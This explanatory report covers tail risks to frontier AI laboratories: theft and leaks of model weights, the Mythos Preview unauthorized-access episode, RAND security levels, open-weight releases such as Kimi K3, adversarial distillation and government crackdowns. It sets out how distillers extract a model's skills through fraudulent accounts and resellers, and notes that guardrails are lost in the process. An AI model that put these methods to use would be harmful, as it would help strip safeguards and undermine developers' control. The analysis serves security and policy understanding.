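# Tail risks to frontier AI development: the spread of highly capable models and sudden government crackdowns

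## What could suddenly change the course of frontier AI development

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A handful of companies do nearly all of it. They spend billions of dollars on each generation of models and commit much of the money years ahead. Their plans depend on keeping control of their strongest models and on governments letting them train and sell those models.

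Either assumption could fail within days. A thief could copy a model, or a competitor could give away one that is nearly as good. Both are examples of proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors its developer did not choose or can no longer control. A government could also order a model off the market or forbid the training of its successor. Either order would be a crackdown, an abrupt government act that stops or sharply restricts the training, release or use of a model. A company that planned only for these events would never build anything, but one that leaves them out of its plans is taking a gamble, perhaps without realizing it.

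### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a document and answer questions about chemistry, whereas many older AI systems did a single job. The standard moves with the technology, as the think tank Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), so a model at the frontier a year ago may be well behind it now. The think tank counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all American-owned, as the clear leaders. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

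Few companies can afford to build frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of building one multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power behind such models. Because so few companies build these models, and only two governments have authority over them, a break-in at one company or a decision by one government can affect much of the field at once.

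All this spending leaves a company with a file of numbers. An AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the numbers, called weights, are the strengths of the connections between them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how training sets the weights. The network produces an output, and where the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with developing a leading system from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

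The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, so outsiders can use the model only through servers run by the developer or a licensed host. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of these releases leave out the training data and process. Without these, a recipient can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

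After release, the provider of a closed model can still watch for abuse, fix a fault for every user at once, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that has published its model's weights can do none of this. It can release a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and users can strip out the guardrails (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests). A company can publish a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

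But openness has solid benefits, and Tse and colleagues list many of them. Some safety research needs direct access to the weights. Organisations with sensitive data can run an open-weight model on their own premises, and security teams can adapt one to their own networks without depending on an outside provider. The largest open-weight models still take a lot of hardware and skill to run, which limits who can use them, whether to help or to harm.

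### How a laboratory pays for its next model

OpenAI's finance chief described the company's business as a loop in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Spending on compute, meaning chips and the power to run them, produces stronger models, which bring in more users. Those users bring in revenue that pays for more compute. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures don't show whether compute drove revenue or the reverse, though Friar believes more compute would have brought in customers faster.

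Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes it possible to trace its money from investors to compute. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports commitments of at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion.

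The laboratory then trains the model. The first stage uses the most computing power, running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a further round of training refines the result. Staff test the model for faults and dangerous abilities, often for months, before the company releases it to customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it $16.28 billion. The company spent $2.4 billion on running its existing models for them and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models.

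The loop has to continue because each model has so little time to earn back its development costs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably did not do so in its four months as the company's leading model. It did not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because the research carries over to later models and visible progress helps a laboratory raise money. Anthropic's more recent figures look healthier, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 by Mowshowitz's account, but most of its spending on computing is for future models whose returns are uncertain.

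Control of the model matters most for revenue. Customers pay Anthropic for Claude because they cannot get it without Anthropic's consent. A rival with the same weights could charge little more than the cost of running them, because it would have no research to fund. A free model of similar ability would put much the same pressure on prices. *Our position on open-weights models*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), notes that open-weight models cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them.

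Protecting models from theft can itself slow development. Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The most tempting target may well be an unreleased model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that stealing a model from inside the laboratory lets a thief catch up with the leading developer, because models are already months old when they are released to the public.

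Government permission matters at more points in the loop: when training starts, at release, and on every day of sales after that. If an order stops sales, the laboratory still has to pay its bills. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its compute money however little its customers use the models, while many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. OpenAI has tried to stay more flexible. Friar says that it commits capital in stages, against real signs of demand, and writes flexibility into its contracts. But she also says that securing the best compute takes commitments made years in advance, so any leading laboratory's flexibility is limited.

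### Tail risks and discontinuities

A tail risk is an outcome that people judge unlikely over a given period but that would have far larger effects than the expected course of events. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve. The period matters because an outcome unlikely this year may be quite likely within ten years.

A discontinuity is a change much larger or faster than the earlier trend would lead one to expect. It overlaps with a tail risk but is not the same thing. If open-weight models gained a few weeks on closed ones every year until they caught up, closed laboratories might lose as much business as they would through a theft, but the change would not be a discontinuity. Posting the weights of the strongest closed model online overnight would be one. A ban that a legislature debates for two years before passing could also break the trend on the day it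 takes effect, though by then nobody would call it a tail risk.

A planner cannot infer tail risks from a central forecast, as an invented example shows. A laboratory thinks next year's revenue will be $80 billion (a 25% chance), $100 billion (50%) or $120 billion (25%). Its central forecast, the median, is $100 billion. The laboratory owes $70 billion for compute, has $30 billion in the bank and has no other costs, so it can pay in all three cases.

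Now add a 4% chance that a theft or a government order cuts revenue to $10 billion, and shrink the other chances in proportion, to 24%, 48% and 24%. Counting up from the bottom, 4% of the probability sits at $10 billion and another 24% at $80 billion. That makes 28%, so the halfway mark still falls at $100 billion and the median has not moved. Even the average has barely changed:

0.04 × 10 + 0.24 × 80 + 0.48 × 100 + 0.24 × 120 = 96.4

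But in the bad case the laboratory has $40 billion to pay a $70 billion bill, so a plan that previously could not fail now fails one time in 25. Median revenue does not show this risk. It would stay at $100 billion for any chance of disaster below one in three, even if the disaster wiped out revenue completely.

Longer commitments carry more of this risk. If the laboratory faced an independent 4% chance of such a break each year, its chance of at least one in five years would be 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. The median forecast for each year would still show no break.

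Real laboratories have protections that the one in the example lacks. Anthropic's $131 billion is a large cushion, and Kahn reports that the company has been moving business customers onto cheaper multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel. These contracts would help if a cheap copy of the model appeared, but presumably much less against a government order, since a company can hardly bill for a service it may not provide. In ordinary years, a laboratory pays for these protections by giving discounts or by holding money it could have spent on growth. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the example's 4% figure, and nobody knows the real one.

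### Three meanings of "risk"

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devotes about 94 pages of its filing to threats to its business. These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and a legal fight with the Pentagon that might put off customers. Both belong in a document for investors, but people often confuse risks to humanity with risks to the company.

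A tail risk can mean harm to people outside the industry, caused by a model or by somebody using it. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The term can also mean harm to one laboratory, such as lost sales, stolen secrets or a ruined reputation, or a change in the pace or direction of the whole field. AI Frontiers offers nuclear power as a precedent for a change to a whole field. The number of plants around the world grew steadily through the 1960s and 1970s, but after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, construction of new plants in the United States stalled until 2013. AI Frontiers blames public backlash and the strict rules that followed. The economics of reactors surely played a part too, but the case shows that an accident at one site can affect a whole industry.

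One of these harms can occur without the others. If a thief sells a laboratory's model weights to a competitor that runs the model behind equally good guardrails, the theft hurts the laboratory but perhaps nobody else. Publishing the same weights may put many people in danger. A laboratory can also go bankrupt without slowing the field much, if other companies hire its staff and acquire its chips.

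Crackdowns would also have mixed effects. An order to withdraw a dangerous model could be a disaster for its developer but make everyone else safer, or it could make people less safe. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. If so, a sudden withdrawal would take a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. Some restrictions might even profit a laboratory. When reports in July 2026 suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated such a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Calling a crackdown a risk to frontier development therefore means only that it would disrupt the laboratories' plans, not that it would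 be the wrong decision.

Milder forms of both events happened in 2026. In June, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. In July, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was better at hacking than earlier open models but not as good as the best closed ones.

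## How models and secrets leave a laboratory through theft, leaks and unauthorized access

Moonshot AI chose to publish Kimi K3, but models and the knowledge behind them can also get out against a developer's wishes, when an outsider breaks in, an employee copies files or somebody leaves a password where strangers can find it. News stories call nearly all of these events "leaks" or "breaches", although a developer can end some of them within an hour and can never end others. The severity of an event depends mostly on what got out.

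### What there is to take

People without authorization can obtain a laboratory's model weights, training methods or internal documents, or use a model running on its servers.

A thief who copies a model's weights needs only two other things to use the model, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organisation RAND (2024), the starting point for much later work on the subject. One is inference compute, the chips and power to run the model. The other is the architecture, the plan of how the parts of the network fit together, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. As with published weights, the developer cannot recall the copy.

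Unauthorized access to a running model gives an intruder less than stealing its weights would. Someone with a stolen login can use the model as a customer would, and may reach one that is not on sale, but the developer can cancel the login. The developer can't take back what the intruder already has, such as working code or a list of software flaws. With enough saved answers, the intruder could also train a rival model, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

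Someone who steals training methods may learn how to build many models, even without taking a finished one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its inventors published it could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained a year of progress could do the same work with roughly a third of the chips. The thief would still need chips, data and good engineers.

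Methods are also harder to guard than weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes and can sit on a few closely monitored servers. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on AI security, points out that a training trick may be just a couple of lines of code. Everyone who uses the trick remembers it, and a developer cannot make them forget it. The developer can only hope that the trick soon goes out of date. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some tricks give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

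Leaked internal documents range from worthless to very damaging. Some describe training methods. Others help an intruder reach more valuable material by showing who has access to what, or where a company keeps its models. A developer can't undo a leak, but it can often make the leaked information useless by changing passwords, moving servers or dropping a plan.

### The known cases

As of early December 2026, there is no public case in which somebody stole the weights of a leading closed model from its developer.

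The closest case to a theft of model weights happened in 2023 with LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Meta was giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and in early March somebody posted the files publicly online. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. But nobody needed to break into Meta, because it had already given out copies on trust. Meta published the next version's weights itself that July. RAND also mentions an arguable second case involving a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

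The other public cases involve documents or access. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned something about how its researchers design models.

The best documented theft took place at Google. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, almost a year after he finished copying the files. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and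 seven of theft of trade secrets, the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The files described Google's chips and networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This information is valuable to someone building a machine to train models, but they would still be a long way from having a trained model.

In July 2025, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed credentials that gave access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AI Frontiers lists this among the industry's internal slip-ups. A developer can cut off such access by cancelling the credentials.

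A more worrying case of unauthorized access came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it to only about 40 organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to the model the same day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

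Anthropic gave its own account in an August risk report, which a security blogger summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key and could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, so nearly all of the two weeks passed before it knew. Nobody reached the weights or any customer data. The two accounts differ on how the group got in, but they probably describe the same episode.

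David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. He was guessing about China, but he also pointed out that thousands of people probably had legitimate access through the chosen companies, and each was a possible way in. Military contractors have had the same problem. Chinese hackers stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter by starting with its less secure suppliers, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team.

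The absence of any publicly known theft of model weights is perhaps some evidence that criminals haven't stolen them, since criminals would be likely to sell, publish or demand a ransom for what they took. It is much weaker evidence that governments haven't. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that had copied a leading model would have good reason to keep quiet, both to avoid a diplomatic crisis and to preserve its access for stealing the next model.

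### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level for each. A laboratory at a given level should withstand most attacks from the matching class and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professionals, mostly without a particular target | Individual professional hackers, and skilled groups that are not trying very hard |
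| SL3 | Serious attacks by criminals or insiders | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | The same few governments, when they want one target badly |

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 specialists, who helped it judge how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack would be for each class of attacker. Eight of the 38 were probably infeasible for the first three classes but not for states, which helps explain why defence gets so much harder above SL3. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because even a perfectly secure network is little use if an employee takes a bribe.

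Some defences exploit the size of the weights by limiting how fast data can leave the servers. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could send out a two-terabyte model in about five and a half hours. A limit of one megabyte a second would stretch the theft to 23 days, giving somebody time to notice. Anthropic has limits of this kind. Some of RAND's specialists thought such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to hinder legitimate work without stopping a thief.

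They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also puts current best practice at frontier laboratories below SL5.

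Laboratories publish little about how secure they are, partly because the details would help attackers. Google stated in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 model had "been aligned with RAND SL2". Anthropic's own security standard, ASL-3, covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to a blogger's summary of the August risk report, the standard excludes sophisticated insiders and states that combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet withstand them. Its protection therefore looks close to SL3, except against the most capable insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's recommendations for the whole industry name SL4.

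Outsiders' estimates of the laboratories' security have risen slowly. The February 2024 talk placed most laboratories between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, some were far behind, and perhaps a few were starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the Mythos incident, puts the frontier companies at about SL3, with some measures from SL4. These are all informed guesses, but they agree with what Anthropic says about its own security. The laboratories may be able to stop a criminal gang, but they cannot count on stopping a determined state.

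Going further would be expensive and would change how people work. The speaker of the 2024 talk guessed that SL5 might take a third of a laboratory's budget, and cited RAND's view that some of the research could take five years. Except when the model is serving customers, RAND's SL5 benchmark requires laboratories to keep weights on a network with no outside connection and to let nobody near them unsupervised. Thiergart doubts that AI companies could adopt the secrecy rules of government programmes and still keep pace, or could persuade their best engineers to move to a data centre in the desert.

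Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had run workloads in prototype isolated environments to measure the lost productivity, though without matching physical security, and it planned to move systems that run models into isolated environments soon. Its deadline for most of a long list of broader security improvements is July 2027. According to the August risk report, AI models are making attackers more capable faster than defences mature, and every new data centre adds more to defend.

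### What happens to a stolen model

A thief who steals the model file needs a cluster of specialised chips to run it, which rules out most hobbyists but not a government or a large company. Running the model for private use need not be expensive. RAND estimated in 2024 that it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At that price, 500 copies each writing a million tokens a day would cost at most $2,500 a day in total. Today's models may cost more to run, but even ten times as much would be trivial compared with the cost of developing a leading system.

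A thief who wanted to sell a stolen model to the public on Anthropic's scale would need a similar amount of hardware, most of it from suppliers who might ask questions.

The file is also useless without software that splits the model across many chips and passes data between them. A thief could probably adapt one of the free programs for running open-weight models, though this could take skilled engineers some time if the architecture is unusual. For long tasks, the thief also needs software that lets the model run commands and use other tools. In March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding product, which would presumably save a thief some of the work of writing that software.

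Once the copy runs, its new owner is as free of the developer's control as anyone running an open-weight model. They can remove the guardrails, retrain the model for a particular job, use its outputs to train smaller models, or pass the file on. Selling it would be risky because the developer might recognise it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* describes one method, in which the developer trains the model to respond oddly to a secret phrase and then tries the phrase on any service it suspects.

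A stolen model gets no updates, so its knowledge stops at its training date and it misses the developer's later corrections. How quickly it falls behind depends on the task. A thief who had copied Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have been behind by mid-July, when Anthropic had both Mythos 5 and an internal model known only as Model 2. But on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Mythos Preview 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%, so the three-month-old copy would still have beaten one of its two successors. A stolen model also keeps the abilities it had when it was copied, and some uses don't require the most capable model available.

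### Are stolen weights worth much?

Banerjee argues, in an essay he admits to having written in a hurry, that model weights often aren't worth stealing. A state like Russia could not make money by selling access, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. Even if it stole a model better than any on the market, OpenAI could release the same model at a lower price. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but probably wouldn't if a free open-weight model were only a couple of months behind. The weights also reveal little about how to build the next model beyond the architecture.

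This argument is mostly convincing for a model already on sale. The thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one, and only while that advantage lasts. A few months' lead in hacking might still be worth a lot to an intelligence agency, which cares more about getting into a particular network soon than about market share. Banerjee doubts that there is much money in stealing a model, but accepts that a thief could use it for surveillance or weapons development, or publish it out of conviction.

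He makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research, and AI Frontiers agrees with him about these. A laboratory has good reason to keep such a model to itself, so outsiders could not buy access instead of stealing it. AI Frontiers warns that if China stole a model able to automate research, the country's energy supply and readiness to build could shift the global balance of technological power. *The Checklist*, an essay on what safe AI development will require, likewise predicts that the weights of the first transformative systems will be among the most sought-after resources in the world. It calls for protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, though one reader objected that this would be too weak for weights this valuable.

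A rough sum shows what the value depends on. Call the speed of research without AI 1. Say the stolen model would raise the thief's speed to *m*, the best free model would raise it to *f*, and the free models need *L* months to catch up. The theft is then worth about *L* × (*m* − *f*) months of unaided research. With invented numbers for a model already on sale:

3 × (1.8 − 1.5) = 0.9

That is less than a month. For an unreleased model, Banerjee imagines one that makes research five times as fast. If free models needed six months to match it, the theft would be worth

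6 × (5 − 1.5) = 21

or nearly two years of unaided work. The sum flatters the thief, since AI research also takes experiments, and those need chips that a stolen model does not supply. The developer would be moving faster during those six months as well, so the thief might catch up without getting ahead.

No laboratory has shown anything like a fivefold speed-up. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. If Model 2 had made a thief's research 1.9 times as fast, the same six months would have been worth only about two and a half months of work. Banerjee's scepticism is therefore still fairly well supported, even for the kind of model he treats as an exception.

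The strongest defences take years to build, so a laboratory that waits until its internal models are clearly worth stealing will have started too late. In its roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Its Model 2 already fits the description of a research model that outsiders cannot buy. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it is more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it. OpenAI's policy requires extra security during development for models that reach its highest risk category, whether or not they are released, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details vague or missing.

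The debate over weights can also draw attention away from other losses. Banerjee notes that anyone able to steal a laboratory's weights has probably stolen many of its training methods too, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods strategically more valuable than any single model. Thiergart adds that an intruder may intend sabotage. Two countries that were about equally advanced in automated research would not need each other's weights, but each would have a strong motive to corrupt the other's models or training data.

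Better protection against other threats could also make theft more tempting. Anthropic now hides parts of its models' reasoning to make distillation harder, and checks its customers more carefully. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects each such measure to make the weights a more attractive target, because it makes every other way to get an unrestricted model harder.

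## How open release and distillation spread near-frontier ability

Several companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of models that trail the leading closed models by a matter of months, so nobody needs to steal a model to get near-frontier ability. American laboratories accuse some of these companies of keeping up by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Open release and distillation happen all the time, so closed laboratories can plan around them as long as the gap between open and closed models stays about the same.

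### Why a developer gives its weights away

A company that publishes its model's weights cannot charge most of the people who use them, but it may reach people who would never have signed up for its service. Moonshot AI hoped for publicity in return when it released Kimi K2 in 2025. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot used the model's licence to ask companies to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

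Developers also hope to set standards. Engineers who have built their tools around one model are likely to try its successor, and Moonshot encourages this by also publishing some of its training software. Governments see the same advantage. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models partly because they could become global standards, and a month later China's State Council called for a stronger open-source ecosystem in its "AI Plus" plan.

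Chinese developers have a further reason to release their models openly, because they are short of chips. In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, Amodei notes that China has limited capacity to make its own. A company without enough servers to meet worldwide demand presumably loses little by letting customers and hosting firms run its model on theirs.

Developers that publish weights for these reasons can later stop. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists the company's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own interface. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, publishes many of its Qwen models but kept the large Qwen3-Max closed. The supply of strong open models depends on a few companies continuing to publish them.

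### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the largest open model until then. K3 works with images as well as text and can take in a million tokens at once. For its first eleven days it was in practice a closed model, available only through Moonshot's website and API. Willison (2026) noted on launch day that Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot released them as promised, along with a detailed technical report.

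The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight, so Moonshot must have rounded most of the weights heavily to save space. The model is still far too big for a home computer. Dell's copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* description names a Dell data-centre server with Nvidia B300 chips as suitable hardware. A company or university department could afford to run K3, but few individuals could.

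Independent tests put K3 just behind the best closed models. K3 scored 57 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests of economically useful work. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59, scored higher. On the firm's private test of long office tasks, K3 came second to Fable 5, with a rating 732 points above that of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. If the ratings follow the usual chess formula, K3 would win about 98 or 99 of every 100 comparisons with K2.6.

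Moonshot's own results for K3 look a little better than the independent scores. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmarks on which the company had published results. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The independent scores deserve more weight because a developer chooses which results to publish.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged that no open model had come so close to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. He writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that DeepSeek got close by very quickly adopting a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, while many American companies were still working on theirs. Moonshot did it by doing all the familiar things well, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. If Lambert is right, K3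 is more worrying for closed laboratories than R1 was, because a company can repeat good engineering more reliably than it can be early to a new kind of model.

### How distillation works

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer writes prompts for the skills it wants the student to learn, such as repairing a faulty program or planning a long task. It sends them to the teacher, often in thousands of variations, and saves the answers. It then discards the bad answers, which for code may only mean running each program to see whether it works, and trains the student on the rest.

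The training resembles the first stage of any language model's education, except that the text comes from the teacher. For every token in a saved answer, the student estimates how likely that token was, given the prompt and the answer so far. Its error over the whole answer is

loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a 20% probability, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds 0.69. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even on prompts it has never seen.

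A laboratory can distil its own model more efficiently than an outsider can, because it can see the probability the model assigned to every possible token. An outsider usually sees only the finished text and needs more examples to learn as much. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make small, cheap versions for customers. People object only when someone distils another developer's model without permission.

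A student model can also learn from a teacher model without copying its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some distillers have Claude write tens of thousands of practice tasks, and DeepSeek had it grade answers against a list of criteria. The student can then attempt the tasks and learn from the grades, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

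Skills transfer well if the prompts cover them, and badly or not at all otherwise. The student's developer does not get the teacher's weights, architecture or training methods, so it still has to build a decent model of its own first. It also can't see any reasoning that the teacher's developer hides. Some distillers try to recover this reasoning by showing the teacher a finished answer and asking it to write out, step by step, how it might have got there. The steps it writes are useful training material, though they may not be the ones it took.

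Anthropic considers guardrails unlikely to transfer through distillation. Filters and monitoring run on the teacher's servers, so the student doesn't inherit them. The student could in principle learn to refuse dangerous requests from the teacher's outputs, but only if its developer kept the refusals in the training data, which it has little reason to do. The developer would have to add its own guardrails.

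Distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. Anthropic concluded in its July statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but cannot bring them level. That is plausible when the student model copies the teacher's answers, since it has no better example to follow. It is less obvious when the student practises on tasks and learns from the teacher's scores, because the teacher may be able to recognise a better solution than it could have written.

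### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, accused three Chinese companies of using it there through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to members of the House of Representatives, according to the website dearhueman.

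In June, Anthropic made its largest accusation, against people linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report, describes a letter in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, a rate any busy programmer might reach.

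Distillation is hard to stop partly because the companies doing it buy access from resellers, who run thousands of accounts at once, mix the distillers' prompts with those of ordinary customers and replace each account that Anthropic bans. A single request for a careful data analysis looks innocent, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when it sees tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same skill, from hundreds of accounts that seem to act together.

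The US government has taken the laboratories' side. In an April memo to federal agencies, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. The September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, along with the American models that each allegedly targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, months before the campaign described in Anthropic's letter. They call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. Their only claim about the Chinese government is that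 it was likely aware of the campaigns.

Anthropic's September report on misuse of Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers December 2025 to August 2026. ThePrint reports that the company disrupted distillation by seven laboratories based in China during that period, including Xiaomi's.

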